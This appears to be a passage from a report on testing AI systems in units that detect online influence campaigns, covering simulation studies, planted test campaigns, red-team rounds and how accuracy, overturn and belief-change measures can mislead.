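Most of these experiments measured overall accuracy, which gives every mistake the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a less accurate team may still be worth having if its people prevent rare but very serious errors. Here is an invented comparison on 1,000 accounts, again counting a wrongful ban as five times as bad as a missed hostile account.

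| | Wrongful bans | Missed accounts | All errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 30 | 150 | 180 | 300 |
| AI alone | 40 | 60 | 100 | 260 |
| Team | 15 | 100 | 115 | 175 |

The team makes more errors than the AI but does much less harm. A unit should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before the test, because afterwards it could choose weights that justify almost any purchase.

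### Measuring influence against a run without operators

A unit cannot count its mistakes without knowing which accounts belong to a campaign, and it never has a complete list for a real one. Platform takedowns are a poor substitute because they mostly contain accounts the platform already knew how to find. Researchers have therefore started to build simulations in which they know who belongs to the campaign.

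*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an influence campaign from reconnaissance to evaluation. In the main runs, language-model agents play 10,000 "civilians", each with a personality, an account and a place in a network of followers. Another 1,000 agents play the operators, and a manager agent guides them in private. Every run has a matched control with the same civilians and rules but no operators or manager.

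Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for an attitude, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a relevant post, a language model rates the post's stance and persuasiveness. A fixed formula then moves the score, allowing for how far the civilian trusts the source and how often they have seen the post. The result is the "directional lift":

Lift = change in average score with operators − change in average score without them

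If the average score rises from 5.00 to 5.30 with operators and from 5.00 to 5.17 in the matched run without them, the lift is 0.13. Subtracting the matched run removes the drift that would have happened anyway. For campaigns that try to lower a score, the researchers reverse the sign.

Over 13 pairs of runs, one campaign produced an average lift of 0.132 for support for eating insects and 0.130 for trust in Russia, while another produced an average lift of 0.336 for lowering trust in public institutions. Both campaigns reached about 49% of civilians, so reach alone would not have revealed the difference. About 30% of recorded exposures changed a civilian's score in the first campaign, compared with 90% in the second.

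### Planting campaigns in real and simulated data

Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted fictional campaigns in real Telegram data. Each planted channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. A detector that flags posts with similar meaning found the busy campaigns but missed the quiet ones.

They also planted campaigns in TeleTwin, a simulated copy of part of Telegram. They started with 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025. They used the posts from March to May to build 100 simulated channels, each with its own language, habits and posting rhythm. Real messages from 20 state-affiliated channels entered the simulation at their original times. Every simulated hour, a language model determined what the other channels would post or forward in response.

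The researchers then compared the twin with the real channels from June to August, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. The twin's daily volume of messages about the conflict correlated at 0.86 with the real volume, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the war, the real volume rose more than tenfold, while the twin's rose only about twofold.

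In the twin, the meaning detector's AUC for a reworded campaign was about 0.6, barely better than guessing, compared with 1.00 in the real data. To catch 80% of a campaign's channels, it had to flag more than half of the genuine channels.

The detector did poorly in the twin mainly because the simulated channels were too alike. They all ran on one model and reacted to the same news, so ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher for similarity than real ones. The campaign channels also published more cover posts in the twin, about 45 a day, which diluted their message. A unit that tested the detector only in the twin might have rejected a useful tool. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn, however, that as more people write with AI, real platforms could become harder to search in the same way.

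### Simulating the team itself

*VIRT-LAB* (Almutairi, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) presents VirT-Lab, a system that simulates teams at work. A user describes the team, its goal and its surroundings in ordinary English. The software creates an agent for each member, with a role, a personality and memories, and places the agents on a map. At each step, an agent can act, talk or wait. A language model checks whether each action is possible, and a scheduler carries out the valid ones in order. The agents answer a survey at the end.

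The researchers ran 20 simulations of a search-and-rescue exercise that human teams had already done. The simulated members expressed emotions such as joy and anger about as often as the human members, but they expressed agreement 370% more often and acknowledged each other's messages 99% less often. They also rated their teams lower than the human members had rated theirs on all six measures of how well the team worked.

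A defence unit could use such a simulation to look for gaps in a procedure, such as a correction that waits for a spokesperson who has gone home. It would be a poor test of whether analysts challenge wrong advice, because agents that agree nearly five times as often as people do would probably challenge too little of it.

### What simulated citizens cannot establish

IO Factory's civilians change their minds according to a formula. Doubling the formula's update rate would double each shift in a score, with no change in real people. The three lifts are statistically significant, but this shows only that the simulator produces them reliably. More runs or more civilians would make the numbers more precise but no more realistic. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

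A unit therefore can't use simulated citizens to predict how many voters a campaign will convince, or whether a correction will win any of them back, but it can use them to check its measurements and compare assumptions. For instance, if a countermeasure barely reduces the lift even in a simulation where it works instantly, the unit has a reason to look for a better one before paying for a field trial.

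### A test plan for a real unit

To find out whether a new AI system helps, a national unit first needs a baseline period of perhaps eight weeks, in which analysts work as before and the unit records its results. The AI can run during this time, giving verdicts that nobody sees or acts on.

A before-and-after comparison would still be weak, because an election might fall in one period and not the other. The unit should then assign new cases at random to analysts without AI or to the full team, while the AI continues to record its own verdict on every case. The unit can then compare the analysts, the AI and the team over the same weeks. To distinguish 80% accuracy from 85% with reasonable certainty, it needs about 900 cases for the analysts without AI and another 900 for the team. At five minutes a case, the two groups together would take 150 hours of analysts' time, or 30 working days at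 five hours a day.

The unit can test the team with **planted campaigns**, for which it knows the right answers, as it doesn't for real cases. It can insert these fictional campaigns into a private copy of real posts and replay the posts at their original speed, without publishing anything. It should include busy and quiet campaigns in each language it covers, along with innocent groups that look coordinated, such as football fans. One batch of 20 would give only a rough detection rate, so the unit should run several.

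**An opposing team** should run some of these campaigns, with its own people and AI, and learn after each round which ones the defenders found. If the defenders find nine of ten in the first round, six in the second and four in the third, they were probably relying on signs that an opponent can easily drop. The opposing team needs to practise against analysts and software together, unlike the bots in La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, which had learned to evade only software. It should also send false reports and floods of alerts, since real attackers may target the analysts.

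| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Share of all campaigns found within a fixed time | An average that leaves out missed campaigns |
| Wrongful actions | Share of genuine accounts affected, by language and group | A single average for everyone |
| Overturn rate | Shares of wrong and of right AI recommendations that reviewers overturn | One combined rate |
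| Effect on the audience | Difference in belief between people who did and didn't receive the response | Views, likes and takedowns |

A team's average detection time can rise even as the team improves. Suppose a unit used to find five of ten campaigns, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours, an average of six hours. With AI it finds eight, after 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 30 and 40 hours. The average has doubled to about 12 hours because the team now finds two difficult campaigns that it used to miss, which took 30 and 40 hours. But the share of all campaigns found within 12 hours has risen from five in ten to six in ten.

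The overall rate of wrongful actions can fall while the rate for one group rises. Suppose the unit wrongly acts against 20 of 10,000 genuine accounts in the national language and 10 of 500 in a minority language. After an update, the counts are 10 and 12. The overall rate falls from 0.29% to 0.21%, but the minority-language rate rises from 2.0% to 2.4%. To measure these rates, people who know the relevant language should recheck a random sample of decisions.

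The overturn rate is the easiest to misread. In this example, planted cases have shown which of 1,000 AI recommendations are wrong.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong ones overturned | 60 | 10 |
| Right ones overturned | 40 | 10 |
| Overturn rate | 10% | 2% |
| Errors left after review | 80 | 40 |

Reviewers now overturn fewer recommendations and the team makes half as many errors, but all of the improvement came from the model. On balance, reviewers used to remove 20 errors and now remove none. The unit should find out why its reviewers now catch only a quarter of the wrong recommendations, or give them work where they help more.

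### Better detection with no measurable change in belief

Even if the unit detects campaigns sooner, makes fewer wrongful decisions in every group, and has reviewers who catch more of the AI's errors, it may still be unable to show any effect on what people believe.

Suppose a campaign in a region of one million adults falsely claims that a mayor has sold the water supply. Left alone, it would reach 30,000 of them and convince 2% of those, or 600 people. If the unit used to stop such campaigns after they had gained 80% of the views they would otherwise get, and now stops them after 40%, the number of people convinced falls from 480 to 240.

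Those 240 people are 0.024% of the region's one million adults. If 10% of adults would say they believed the claim anyway, the difference between two surveys of 2,000 people each has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, nearly 80 times the effect. To detect the effect reliably, the unit would have to survey more than 24 million people each time.

The true effect could also be zero. People may see a claim without believing it, or hear it from a neighbour after the posts have gone. Olejnik and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, who found that reshares on social media spread political news without detectably affecting beliefs or opinions. If a survey shows no difference, the unit can't know whether its work had no effect or one too small for the survey to detect.

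The unit would learn more by studying only people who had already seen the claim. With a platform's help, it could show a correction to a randomly chosen half of them, later ask both halves what they believe, and then show the correction to the other half. In this example, about 3,800 people in each half would be enough to detect the effect of a correction that completely undid the campaign's. The unit could do this with a rumour about a mayor, but not with a false closing time on election day, when every voter needs the correction immediately.
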